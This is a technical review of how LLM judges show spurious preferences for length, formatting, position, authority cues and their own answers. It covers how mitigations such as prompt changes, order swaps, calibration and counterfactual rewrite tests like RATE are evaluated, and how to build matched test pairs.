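# Testing Whether Bias Mitigations Remove Spurious Preferences in LLM-as-Judge Evaluation

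## How language models judge answers, and how their biases are corrected

A judge is a language model that scores answers or picks the better of two. Developers use judges because essays, summaries and advice have no answer key, and human graders are slow and expensive. But judges also favour features that don't necessarily make an answer better, such as its length, its headings and bullet points, its position in the prompt, or the fact that the judge's own model wrote it. Such a tendency is called a spurious preference. A mitigation is any change to the prompt, the texts, the judge or the scores that is meant to reduce it. Published mitigations usually come with a figure for how far the bias fell, but measured bias can fall for several reasons, even if the preference remains.

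A judge scoring a single answer receives the question, the answer and a rubric describing what each mark means. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical template in which the model writes feedback on the answer, then gives an integer score from 1 to 5. The prompt can also include a reference answer that would earn full marks. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads the question and two answers and picks the better one. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, mostly use comparison because they consider a single score given without a reference answer to be easily influenced by context. Li and colleagues note that industry often needs a score even when there is nothing to compare the answer with.

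Leaderboards turn large numbers of such verdicts into a ranking of models. A team training two versions of a model can keep the one the judge prefers. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the verdict is the training reward, so a judge that favors long answers can, over many updates, train a model to write them. *LLM-as-a-Judge / Autoraters*, a primer for practitioners, lists model development, training and monitoring live products among the established uses of LLM judges.

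Language models also judge search results. Microsoft uses GPT models to label which pages are relevant to a query in Bing, as Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*. They also measured what happens when the same judge helps produce a system's results and then scores them. They had a judge called Umbrela reorder the results of search systems from a 2024 track of TREC, a long-running evaluation campaign for search. Human assessors found the reordered results better. But when Umbrela also did the scoring, twelve systems scored above 0.95 on a ranking measure with a maximum of 1, while the same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels.

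### The main suspects

Ye and colleagues illustrate the problem with two answers to a school exercise, which asks for the dot product of the vectors (−3, 5) and (−2, 1). Both answers get 11, but A states the method (multiply corresponding elements, then sum) while B talks about "top numbers" and "bottom numbers". They count A as the better answer. They then make two altered versions of B. One adds chatter with no new information, and the other cites page 45 of an invented 2020 book on basic arithmetic by Smith. Neither change improves B, so a judge that chose A before should choose it again. A judge that switches to the padded version has a length preference, and one that switches to the version with the fake citation has a preference for authority cues.

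The same exercise works for the other main suspected biases. If the verdict changes when B is shown first instead of second, that suggests position bias. If it changes when B's steps are set as a bulleted list with bold headings, that suggests formatting bias. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, is harder to picture this way, because one cannot change who wrote a text without changing the text.

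The example comes from CALM, a framework in which Ye and colleagues catalogued twelve biases and automated the tests for them. Besides position, length, authority and own authorship, the list covers the influence of a famous model's name, a claimed majority opinion, irrelevant details, emotional tone, the author's stated social identity and being told that an answer is a revised draft. It also includes overlooking bad reasoning behind a correct result, and giving verdicts that depend on whether the judge first reasons step by step. For most of these biases, the main measure is a robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the alteration. Ye and colleagues also ran each judge twice on unaltered material, and these repeat runs are very important for interpreting the other results.

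| Judge | Length | Emotional tone | Plain repeat, factual questions | Position | Fake authority | Plain repeat, preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.900 | 0.804 | 0.998 | 0.566 | 0.662 | 0.906 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.915 | 0.653 | 0.990 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.856 |
| GPT-4o | 0.977 | 0.699 | 0.998 | 0.776 | 0.787 | 0.925 |
| GLM-4 | 0.887 | 0.679 | 0.970 | 0.781 | 0.796 | 0.884 |
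| Claude-3.5 | 0.952 | 0.660 | 0.999 | 0.832 | 0.865 | 0.915 |
| Qwen2 | 0.884 | 0.651 | 0.994 | 0.760 | 0.779 | 0.904 |

*Share of verdicts unchanged, from Ye and colleagues. Length and tone belong with the first repeat column, position and authority with the second.*

GPT-4-Turbo kept its verdict in 84.6% of cases when fake authorities were added, and in 85.6% when it simply repeated the judgment. Nearly all of its apparent bias could therefore be random variation between runs. The fake authorities clearly did affect ChatGPT, which kept its verdict in 66.2% of cases with them and 90.6% on a simple repeat. This measure, the robustness rate, also doesn't show the direction of a bias, so a judge that penalizes citations can score the same as one that rewards them.

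The direction of a bias matters most for length, because some judges prefer longer answers and others prefer shorter ones. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* tested five judges and found that Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers (+0.24 to +0.44), GPT-4o showed little preference, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter ones (−0.12). The direction can also change with the task. Fronset's *Evaluation Bias and Measurement Reliability* (2026), the journal of a commercial benchmark, reports that on one document-analysis task the answers its judges picked averaged 6,422 tokens (word fragments), against 3,405 for those they rejected. On language detection, the picked answers averaged 58 tokens and the rejected ones 268. Fronset treats this as bias in the scoring, which is probably premature, since a longer analysis of a document may simply be a better one.

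CALM's twelve biases do not include formatting, which may be a larger bias than any of them. In Soumik's baseline figures, style bias ranges from 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of marked-up text over plain prose, while position bias never exceeds 0.04. Fronset also finds little order effect. Over 54,334 judgments, the answer shown first averaged 7.87 out of 10 and the one shown last averaged 7.73. Position bias seems to have faded with newer models, but these judges and measures differ too much from CALM's to prove it. By contrast, Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models in which greater capability did not reduce judges' preference for their own answers.

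### Where mitigations act

Changing the prompt is the easiest mitigation. The prompt can include a detailed rubric that narrows what the judge can reward, an instruction to work through the problem step by step before comparing answers, or a warning to disregard a named bias. Ye and colleagues recommend such warnings. In their tests, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by roughly 1 to 7%, depending on the judge. Apollo Research (2026) found that extended reasoning substantially improves small judges but has almost no effect on the strongest ones.

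Any edit to a prompt can change the scores, though. When Li and colleagues listed the rubric from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5, GPT-4o changed its score on 20 to 24% of answers, depending on the dataset, at a sampling temperature of zero. Replacing the numerals with letter grades changed 18 to 20% of scores. So a mitigation that adds a paragraph to the prompt may well shift scores even if the paragraph has nothing to do with the bias.

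Other mitigations change how the answers are presented. In an order swap, the judge sees each pair twice, with the answers in opposite positions. The evaluator often records a tie when the two verdicts disagree, which cancels out a preference for the first answer. Evaluators can also strip headings, bold type and lists, leaving both answers as plain prose. Paraphrasing also changes the wording. Another model rewrites both answers in a common style to hide phrasing that might lead a judge to favour its own work.

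Other methods change the judge itself. Fine-tuning trains it further on examples in which the feature doesn't indicate quality, such as good short answers beside poor long ones. Steering changes the judge's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) but not its weights. Researchers look for a direction in those activations that tracks the bias and subtract it as the judge runs.

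Aggregation pools several judges in the hope that their biases differ. Apollo Research had models rate failures in 2,904 records of AI agents' work and found that averaging across different models worked better than averaging repeated runs of one model. The gain shrinks when the judges tend to make the same errors. In *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, Podkopaev (2026) therefore proposes giving less weight to judges whose outputs correlate strongly. Dietz and colleagues would leave out the vote of any judge related to the system under test.

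The last way to correct bias is to adjust the scores themselves. A regression can estimate how much of a score is associated with length or style and subtract that part, as in length-controlled win rates. Calibration shifts or rescales a judge's scores to match a standard. Fronset, for example, maintains a table of 468 measured offsets for its 26 judges.

### What a lower bias figure can mean

A test of the invented citation's effect might use 100 counterfactual pairs, each made of two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, only in the citation. Suppose the judge picks the version with the citation 70 times and the plain one 30 times. Its signed bias score, the first share minus the second, is +0.40. If the score drops after a mitigation is applied, the hoped-for explanation is that the judge no longer responds to citations.

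The judge may also have become noisier. If a long new prompt turns half of the judge's verdicts into coin flips, the score falls to +0.20 even though the preference behind the other half is unchanged. The noise also lowers discriminability, which is how often the judge picks the better answer when one answer is clearly better. In this example, a discriminability of 90% would fall to 70%.

A third possibility is that an offset cancels the preference on average but leaves it in place for individual pairs. Judges that favour long document analyses and short language labels could show an average length bias of zero across a benchmark even though length affects their judgments on every task in it. Finally, the preference may have moved to another cue. A judge that now ignores bracketed references might still reward the words "as any standard textbook confirms". The bias score for citations can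 be the same in all these cases, so we can't tell from the score alone which one has occurred.

### From the first judge benchmarks to the audits of 2026

LLM-as-judge evaluation took its present form in 2023, when Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4's verdicts agreed closely with human preferences in conversation. Their MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn chat prompts, is still in use. Zheng's group also examined position effects. Koo and colleagues showed in 2023 that a claimed majority opinion sways judges, and Chen and colleagues showed in 2024 that fabricated citations do too. CALM brought these findings together under one procedure.

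By 2026 LLM judges were deciding what customers see. FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026) reports that Netflix has one model write the short explanations that accompany its recommendations and a second model pass or reject them. During one experiment, the second model judged several hundred thousand explanations a week. People rescore about 300 items a week, and Netflix adjusts the judge if its scores have drifted from theirs. A person must approve any change to the judge's rubric.

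MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, was unusual in worrying that its judges raised too many false alarms. Russell (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, reports that the company softened the rubrics, chose a model for each judge separately, and kept a flag only if repeated runs all agreed on it. The share of flags that were correct rose from 0.6% to 49%. Any judge told to be lenient will flag less, so it is more informative that the 21 revised judges still caught every failure in a separate set of egregious ones. That set does not show whether they also catch borderline failures.

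Routine checks are usually less thorough. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* advises having experts label 30 to 50 samples and write down their reasons, which are then used to correct the judge. That is enough to expose a misread rubric but far too few to measure a modest bias, because with 50 counterfactual pairs, the 95% margin of error on a signed bias score near zero is about ±0.28. Tools for fuller audits include *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), published at RAND, an American research institute.

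Google also issued audit guidance in October 2026, as Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. Google advises teams to score the same output several times to check that the scores are stable, and to compare the judge with human experts using a measure that corrects for chance agreement. It also advises them to use several judges. Teams can either give each judge a single criterion, so that polished writing does not raise the accuracy score, or run at least two different models on the same output and check whether their scores differ.

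The advice on chance agreement is the most valuable of these. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a National University of Singapore study, Ahmed, Sahai and Leong had 14 models assess feedback on faulty student programs. The models recognised over 96% of the correct feedback but less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. If 90% of the feedback were correct, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would agree with the experts 89% of the time, while a judge that approved everything would agree 90% of the time. The first judge's Cohen's kappa, a standard chance-corrected measure of agreement, would be about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

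A judge's stability is much weaker evidence. On CALM's factual questions, Claude-3.5 repeated its verdict 99.9% of the time, yet a change in emotional tone altered a third of its verdicts. Agreement between models doesn't help much either when they share a fault. If two judges each miss three quarters of the wrong answers, their approval of the same answer is a poor reason to think it's right.

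## Deciding that a preference is spurious, and what removing it would mean

Whether a preference is spurious depends on what the evaluation is for. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) informally describe a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something in its input that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter, and leave that decision to the analyst in each application. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a more formal register should make no difference to a judge checking whether claims fit their evidence, but should matter to a judge of tone. Similarly, headings help a reader find the right step in a repair guide but mostly get in the way in a short story.

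Length is harder to judge, because extra words can be padding or can make an answer more complete. Soumik's test set includes both cases. In 50 pairs, a model tried to expand an answer without adding facts, and the expanded versions averaged nearly three times the length. In another 25, Soumik cut a thorough answer to about 40% of its length, so the longer version was more complete. Llama leaned towards the longer version in the padded pairs (+0.44). It also chose the longer version in 88% of the truncated pairs, where that was the right choice. Counting only how often Llama picks the longer answer would therefore combine errors with correct judgments.

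### Stating what the benchmark measures

The easiest way to settle such cases is to write down, before any testing, what makes an answer better. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 questions for people who use LLM judges. Several bear directly on spuriousness: what the evaluation measures, what good behaviour looks like, who the audience is, whether the criteria depend on the task, and what the criteria miss. It contrasts summaries that inform decisions in healthcare with book reviews on an online forum. An extra sentence about a rare side effect may well be useful in the first but clutter in the second.

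Many benchmarks lack a usable statement of this kind. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". The paper recommends stating what a benchmark excludes as well as what it covers, and the exclusions are the useful part for a bias test. A benchmark of customer-support answers might state that the better answer is the one that gets the fault fixed sooner, that numbered steps count in an answer's favour when the repair must be done in order, and that formatting otherwise doesn't matter. Under that statement, a preference for numbered steps is legitimate for an ordered repair and spurious in a reply about refunds, whereas a criterion of "overall helpfulness" would not settle either case.

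Where answers can be checked, the standard for a legitimate preference can be as simple as "the correct answer wins". *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, factual questions and code to separate legitimate from illegitimate self-preference, looking at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. The 97% is weak evidence of fairness, since a judge that always chose its own answer would score just as well if that answer were usually the correct one.

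We can't use correctness to choose between two right answers, though, and padding and headings matter most in those comparisons. We also can't use it to judge essays or advice, because they have no answer key.

### Asking readers about matched pairs

For these cases, an evaluator can show people two versions of an answer with the same content and ask which they prefer. Soumik did this for formatting, using 30 pairs in which the same answer appeared in markdown (headings, bullets and bold type) and in plain prose. Two annotators picked the version they would rather read and use, and they chose markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. Soumik defines bias as a systematic preference that human readers don't share, and so counts all of these judges except GPT-4o as biased.

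The 73% figure understates Llama's preference because Llama chose plain prose only 3% of the time and presumably called the remaining pairs ties, whereas the annotators recorded no ties. Llama's signed bias score is +0.70, slightly above Claude's +0.66, and the annotators' score is +0.14.

This is weak evidence about readers. One of the two annotators was the study's author, who knew the hypothesis and could see which version had the headings. The two chose markdown at different rates (63% and 50%) and agreed on 53% of the pairs, while independent choices at those rates would agree on 50%. Agreement this low could mean that the choice is ambiguous for human readers, as Soumik concludes, or that the annotators were careless. Soumik had to drop a third volunteer who picked the first response all 30 times. The paper gives a margin of about ±13 points on the 57%, but data from two people can't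 show how much readers in general differ. The gap for the Gemini models is wide enough that most of these doubts don't undermine it, but the 57% is too uncertain to use as a target.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found that readers like lists much more than this. It used 100 matched pairs for each of five features and took the majority of three human judgments on each pair. People chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while reward models (models trained to score another model's answers during its training) chose it in 60.1%. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. But people and reward models both chose the list version in 89.5% of pairs.

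Majority voting explains some of the gap between that figure and Soumik's 57%. If each reader independently preferred the list 80% of the time, a majority of three would prefer it about 90% of the time. The questions also differed, since Bharadwaj and colleagues used one-sentence questions that people had asked chatbots, while a fifth of the pairs in Soumik's full set were creative writing.

Readers may also disagree about whether two versions have the same content. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, three annotators decided whether an edited scientific sentence claimed more than its evidence supported. They agreed on every change of format, but their agreement was only 0.689 on padded sentences and 0.404 on elaborated ones, both below the 0.75 threshold that Chen, Chen and colleagues had set in advance. Some of the padding did make claims, as a phrase like "as is well known" does. So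 an evaluator can treat formatting as separate from content with some confidence, but should be much more careful with length.

A benchmark meant for scientists should probably take its standard from researchers rather than a general crowd. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé et al., 2026) analysed 102 researchers' 12,249 comparisons of scientific answers. After controlling for citations and content, it found that length had no significant effect on the researchers' choices, while judges built on Gemma and Qwen strongly preferred longer answers. The researchers also preferred fewer citations, spread over more sources.

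### When people share the preference

Some of these supposed biases may simply be what people like. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) looked at votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' answers. Winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160, and winners also tended to have more bold type and lists. GPT-4 had the same preferences, usually more strongly, and also favoured emojis and links, which the human voters did not. The Arena answers weren't matched for content, so some of the longer ones may have won because they were better, which is a further reason to doubt that the preference for length is spurious. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a correction for length, but acknowledges that zero correlation between length and score may be the wrong target, because people often favour detailed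 answers and sometimes ask for long ones.

Bharadwaj and colleagues accept the point and aim for the human rate, not 50%. After they trained reward models to disfavour lists, disagreement with the human majority rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. Over-correcting a preference that humans share would produce such a rise, but so could chance, since the 95% interval for the change runs from −5.4 to +14.9 points.

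A judge's preference can be partly spurious even when people share it, because the judge's preference may be stronger. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, measured a bias towards longer responses of 12.9% for people and 17.3% for LLM judges. If human taste is the standard, only the excess in the judges' bias is spurious.

Human preference isn't always the right standard, either. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that annotators reward flattery, and that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of which answer people prefer. In a benchmark of factual accuracy, a judge's preference for such answers is spurious even when people share it. Zhang and colleagues add that a preference intrinsic to people can still do harm in training, because a model can add bold type far more easily than it can improve its content. This is a good reason to be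 stricter with a judge whose verdicts serve as a training reward than with one that ranks finished models once.

The written statement of what the benchmark measures therefore has to come first. If the benchmark is supposed to predict what users will like, the judge should prefer headings as often as users do, and pushing it to an even split introduces an error. If the benchmark measures accuracy, the judge should be indifferent to headings even if users are not.

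### How the preference varies by topic

A single human rate for headings also hides differences between kinds of question. Soumik broke down the judges' markdown preference by topic:

| Judge | Mathematics and reasoning | Coding and technical | Factual questions | Following instructions | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.00 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +1.00 | +0.90 | +1.00 | +0.50 | 0.00 |
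| GPT-4o | +0.35 | −0.15 | +0.40 | +0.35 | −0.45 |
| Llama | +0.25 | +0.40 | +0.70 | +0.55 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.95 | +0.85 | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.40 |

*Signed bias scores for markdown over plain prose, from Soumik. Each cell rests on 20 verdicts.*

Claude chose markdown every time in mathematics and had no preference in creative writing. Soumik acknowledges that judges may prefer markdown in technical answers because it makes them more readable. The human study can't settle this because it doesn't report human preference rates by topic. Claude's +1.00 isn't a bias if readers want headings in mathematics as consistently as Claude does, but it is a very large bias if they want them 57% of the time there too.

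### Three conditions for removal

Suppose a mitigation lowers Claude's average but leaves the +1.00 in mathematics. It would be tempting to decide at that point that headings are useful in mathematics after all. To rule this out, the tester should fix the meaning of "removed" before the test. A reasonable definition has three conditions:

1. The judge's verdicts do not change when only the feature changes.
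2. They still change when the quality of the answer changes.
3. Both of these hold within each topic and kind of answer, and not only on average.

The condition on the feature is what Veitch and colleagues call counterfactual invariance. They write it as *f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′)), where *X*(*z*) is the text with the feature set to *z* and *f* is the model's prediction. For a judge, this means, for example, that if an answer written in plain prose beats a rival, it should still win when headings are added to it. When the judge compares the two versions of one answer directly, it should call a tie or choose each version equally often, which gives a signed bias score of zero. If the stated purpose is to match readers' taste, the target is the readers' own score instead of zero.

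A judge that calls every pair a tie never changes its verdict under irrelevant edits, so verdicts must also be shown to respond to quality. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* proves that a judge's stability under irrelevant edits sets neither an upper nor a lower bound on its sensitivity to relevant ones. The paper also measures both for seven judges deciding whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence. Changes of format, register or word order left the verdict unchanged 94.5% of the time, so a test using only irrelevant edits would have rated these judges highly. Edits that made the claim broader or more certain should have changed the verdict, but did so only 31.9% of the time.

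The test should include some quality changes that normally come with the feature. For example, a judge corrected for length must still prefer a complete answer to a truncated one, and on some tasks correcting for length does harm. Soumik tried a mitigation that combined a rubric, step-by-step reasoning and an order swap. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for padded answers fell from +0.40 to +0.32, but its rate of choosing the complete answer over the truncated one also fell, from 100% to 88%. The second drop is only three verdicts in 25, but a tester who measured only the preference for padding would have missed it.

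An invented example shows why both conditions must hold within topics. Half of a benchmark's topics are technical and half are creative, and under its written statement, formatting doesn't count. The judge picks the version with headings 90 times in 100 on technical topics (a bias of +0.8) and 50 times in 100 on creative ones (0), so its average bias is +0.4. Subtracting 0.4 everywhere lowers the rate to 70 in 100 on technical topics (+0.4) and 30 in 100 on creative ones (−0.4). The average bias is now zero, but the average distance from zero is still 0.4, because the correction moved half of the bias to the creative topics and reversed its sign.

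This would still distort a ranking. A model that uses headings in technical answers and plain prose in stories would beat an equally good model with the opposite habits 70% of the time on every topic. If the next version of the benchmark were 80% technical, the average bias would return to +0.24.

GPT-4o looks nearly neutral in Soumik's data, with an average score of +0.10, but its preference may vary by topic. Its topic scores range from −0.45 to +0.40 and are 0.34 from zero on average, though some of that spread is noise because 20 verdicts give a margin of error of about ±0.4. The effects of other cues also vary by domain. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), among cues meant to lower a score, claims about majority opinion had the largest effect on reasoning benchmarks, and appeals to authority had the largest effect on knowledge-heavy ones. Some cues meant to raise a score lowered it.

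Checking each topic separately requires more matched pairs. With 400 pairs, the margin of error on a bias score near zero is about ±0.1 for the average across topics, but ±0.2 for each of four equally sized topics. The tester therefore needs to decide in advance on a few broad topics and on the largest remaining bias that would count as negligible.

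## Building test pairs in which only the suspect feature differs

To build counterfactual pairs, the tester chooses answers, edits each one to add or remove the feature, checks that the content is otherwise unchanged, shows the judge each pair in both orders, and sets some pairs aside for the final test. A mistake at any step can produce a bias score that has little to do with the feature.

### Choosing answers and editing them

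The feature has to make sense for the chosen answers. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to change the emotional tone of chatbot replies, but some replies were neutral questions with no tone to change. After two rewrites, a question about folding clothes "so they're perfectly square" became one about folding them so they're "frustratingly square". Bharadwaj and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested for flattery. A model can only flatter a user who has expressed a view, so they generated 100 questions that contained an opinion, such as whether modern art is "just lazy".

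It also helps to take answers from several models, so that the result doesn't depend on one model's style. *Inside the Unfair Judge* uses 4,500 questions, spread evenly over nine benchmarks, with answers from a pool of six models.

The cleanest edits insert text around the answer without changing it, so the answer's wording can't explain a difference in score. *Inside the Unfair Judge* tests whether a famous name sways a judge by putting "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" in front of the same answer. It tests the pull of majority opinion by appending a note that 92% of reviewers found the answer helpful, or that 87% found it unhelpful. Having both a flattering and an unflattering version also shows whether the judge responds to the cue in both directions.

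Length and tone are harder to isolate because changing them requires rewriting the answer, which may change other features too. Many studies reuse the 142-question set that Guiming Chen's group published in 2024, in which GPT-4 added either rich formatting or references to existing answers. *VoirDire* (2026) notes that these rewrites can also rephrase or expand the answer. In one example, GPT-4 added a title, emojis and bold type to a plain explanation of night and day. A judge that prefers such a version may be responding to any of these additions or to a fuller explanation.

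One remedy is to test the parts of an edit separately. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, built 200 pairs from general-knowledge questions and 200 from financial ones. In each pair, one version had an added block of citations but no new relevant facts. GPT-5.5 chose the cited version 85.8% of the time on the general-knowledge pairs. The researchers then made six variants of the block: the full block, its empty frame, only the source names, only the evidence text, only the sentence numbers, and extra length alone. The full block and the source names had the strongest effects, while extra length and evidence text could not account for the preference. The judges were therefore probably responding to the appearance of a source, and a mitigation that only shortened the answers would not have addressed the cause.

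Editing a few words to change one attribute also changes the wording, so Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, describe every such edit as a compound treatment. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence in each question, it changed its answer to 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate.

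A third version of each answer is therefore worth making at this stage. This version is a paraphrase that keeps the suspect feature unchanged but changes about as much text as the real edit does. Yang and colleagues measured the share of tokens that the real edit changed, then asked a model for a paraphrase that changed the same share, to within half a percentage point. If 50 attempts failed, they used the closest paraphrase that did not exceed that share.

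### Rewriting twice to cancel side effects

Some side effects of rewriting are predictable. For example, GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever else it is told to change. Reber and colleagues devised RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) to remove such effects. The method compares the rewrite with a rewrite of the rewrite instead of with the original.

Researchers tested rewriting reviews twice, using a feature that shouldn't affect the score: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They misspelled some of the words in the reviews that started with a vowel, then scored the reviews with a reward model. One misspelled review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the spelling, and the new version scored −5.6. Comparing these two scores suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version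 to start with a vowel again. This third version was also spelled correctly and scored −5.6, so the difference between the two rewrites is zero.

As Reber's team misspelled a larger share of the words, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while RATE's stayed close to it.

In symbols, let *R*(*y*) be the score of answer *y*. Let Re(*y*, 1) be the answer rewritten to have the feature, and Re(*y*, 0) the answer rewritten to lack it. If the original lacks the feature, its estimated effect is

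*R*(Re(*y*, 1)) − *R*(Re(Re(*y*, 1), 0)).

If the original has the feature, the estimate is

*R*(Re(Re(*y*, 0), 1)) − *R*(Re(*y*, 0)).

RATE averages these differences over all the answers. Neither formula includes the original answer's score, so its typos can affect the result only if traces of them survive rewriting.

Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average under two assumptions. The first is that rewriting has the same side effects whether it adds or removes the feature. For example, GPT-4o must be as likely to fix a typo in either case. The second is that these side effects change the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. This assumption would fail if a typo lowered the score by two points in a long answer but only one in a short answer.

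The same arithmetic works for length. The paper prints eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations for lay readers, with their scores from the reward model ArmoRM.

| Original answer | Original score | After first rewrite | After second rewrite | Effect of length, one rewrite | Effect of length, RATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, on shooter games | 0.11672 | 0.15462 (longer) | 0.14736 (shorter) | +0.03790 | +0.00726 |
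| Long, on gravity | 0.07939 | 0.07770 (shorter) | 0.08309 (longer) | +0.00169 | +0.00539 |
| Average of all eight | | | | +0.019 | +0.002 |

*Effects calculated from the scores that Reber and colleagues print.*

The answer about shooter games was casually written, with sentences that began in lower case. Most of its score gain remained after GPT-4o shortened it again, which suggests that ArmoRM was rewarding the tidier prose. Eight answers are far too few to measure ArmoRM's preference for length, but they show how much of an apparent preference can come from the rewriting.

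This can change how well a mitigation appears to work. The company NCSOFT had built a reward model to correct several biases of an earlier one, including its preference for long answers. The usual test compares the average scores of long and short answers. Reber and colleagues found that the improvement on length was smaller under RATE than this test suggested, and that the new model may have started to penalise complexity. Their method is also cheap, costing about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

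For a judge that compares two answers, the tester can show it the two rewrites side by side, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did.

RATE can't remove a side effect that depends on the direction of the rewrite, and this matters most for length. A model may add a useful fact when it lengthens an answer, then drop it when it shortens the answer again. The fact then appears only in the longer version, and RATE's estimate of the effect of length includes the fact's value, so the tester still has to check the content.

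### Checking that the content is unchanged

Rewriting models can change more than the suspect feature, and the extra changes are easy to overlook. Reber and colleagues print a change of tone in which a sentence calling potatoes, okra and other vegetables popular choices became one calling them unpopular choices. A judge that scores the second version lower may be penalizing the factual error rather than the tone.

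Chen and colleagues used a stricter procedure for their edits to scientific claims. One family of models wrote the edits, and a second checked that the facts were unchanged and the lengths comparable. The three annotators then compared the sentences without knowing which had been edited. The judges under test came from a third family. If one model wrote, checked and judged the edits, it might miss a change as a judge for the same reason it missed it as a checker.

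Padding phrases such as "in practice" often changed what a sentence claimed. In the human check, most annotators saw a change in the strength of the claim in 67.4% of a first batch of 46 padded sentences. The model kept using these phrases despite three revisions of the instructions. When a program rejected any sentence containing a phrase from a fixed list, the rate fell to 10.9% in a new batch of 46.

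The annotators still disagreed about the new batch. One thought an added explanatory phrase changed the claim in 32 of the 46 sentences, while the other two almost never thought so. The written instructions didn't specify whether naming something more precisely counts as a change of content. A tester who plans to use padded answers should decide this before the annotators start, with a few examples that count as a change and a few that don't.

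These difficulties affect how many pairs the tester has to write. Chen and colleagues kept 96 of the 98 edits to format, register or word order, but none of the 92 that padded or elaborated a sentence, because the annotators' agreement on those fell below the threshold. A formatting test may therefore need few spare pairs, but a length test could need several times as many candidates as it finally uses.

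Pairs that pass every check can look artificial, so some natural pairs are useful too. Zhao and colleagues added 1,000 pairs of ordinary outputs that reached the same final answer but differed in how they displayed their sources. Two annotators checked 200 of these pairs and agreed that 183 were equivalent. A judge's preference might be justified in the other 17, which is a drawback of using natural text.

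### Placing each version in both positions

Judges can favour the first or second answer, so the position of the answer with the suspect feature has to vary. Soumik's data set of 375 pairs shows what can go wrong. Most of the pairs use 50 questions, ten each from mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual questions and instruction following.

| Kind of pair | Pairs | First answer | Second answer | Correct verdict |
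|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical answers | 50 | Any text | The same text | Tie |
| Padded expansion | 50 | Longer version in 34 pairs, shorter in 16 | The other version | Tie |
| Truncation | 25 | Complete answer | The same answer cut to about 40% | First |
| Formatting | 50 | Markdown | Plain prose | Tie |
| Formatting, reversed | 50 | Plain prose | Markdown | Tie |
| Answers by different models | 150 | Varies | Varies | Tie |

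*The design of Soumik's data set. The last group serves to measure self-preference.*

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the padded expansions, which averaged 178 words, compared with 64 for the base answers. But some expansions were shorter than their base answers, so the first answer was the longer one in only 34 of the 50 pairs. An earlier analysis had counted every vote for the first answer as a vote for the longer one.

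A judge that always picks the longer answer would choose the first slot 34 times and the second 16 times. Scoring by slot would give it a length bias of (34 − 16)/50 = +0.36, when it should be +1.00. A judge that ignores length and always picks the first answer would score +1.00, when it should score close to zero.

Soumik corrected the error by checking which answer in each pair was actually longer. The published baseline figures, such as +0.44 for Llama 3.3 and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, use this scoring. The correction doesn't fully remove the effect of position. The longer answer still comes first 68% of the time, so a judge that always picks the first answer would now score +0.36. Soumik's five judges had a position bias of at most 0.04, which could shift their length scores by only about 0.01. A judge with a strong position bias would need to be shown every pair in both orders.

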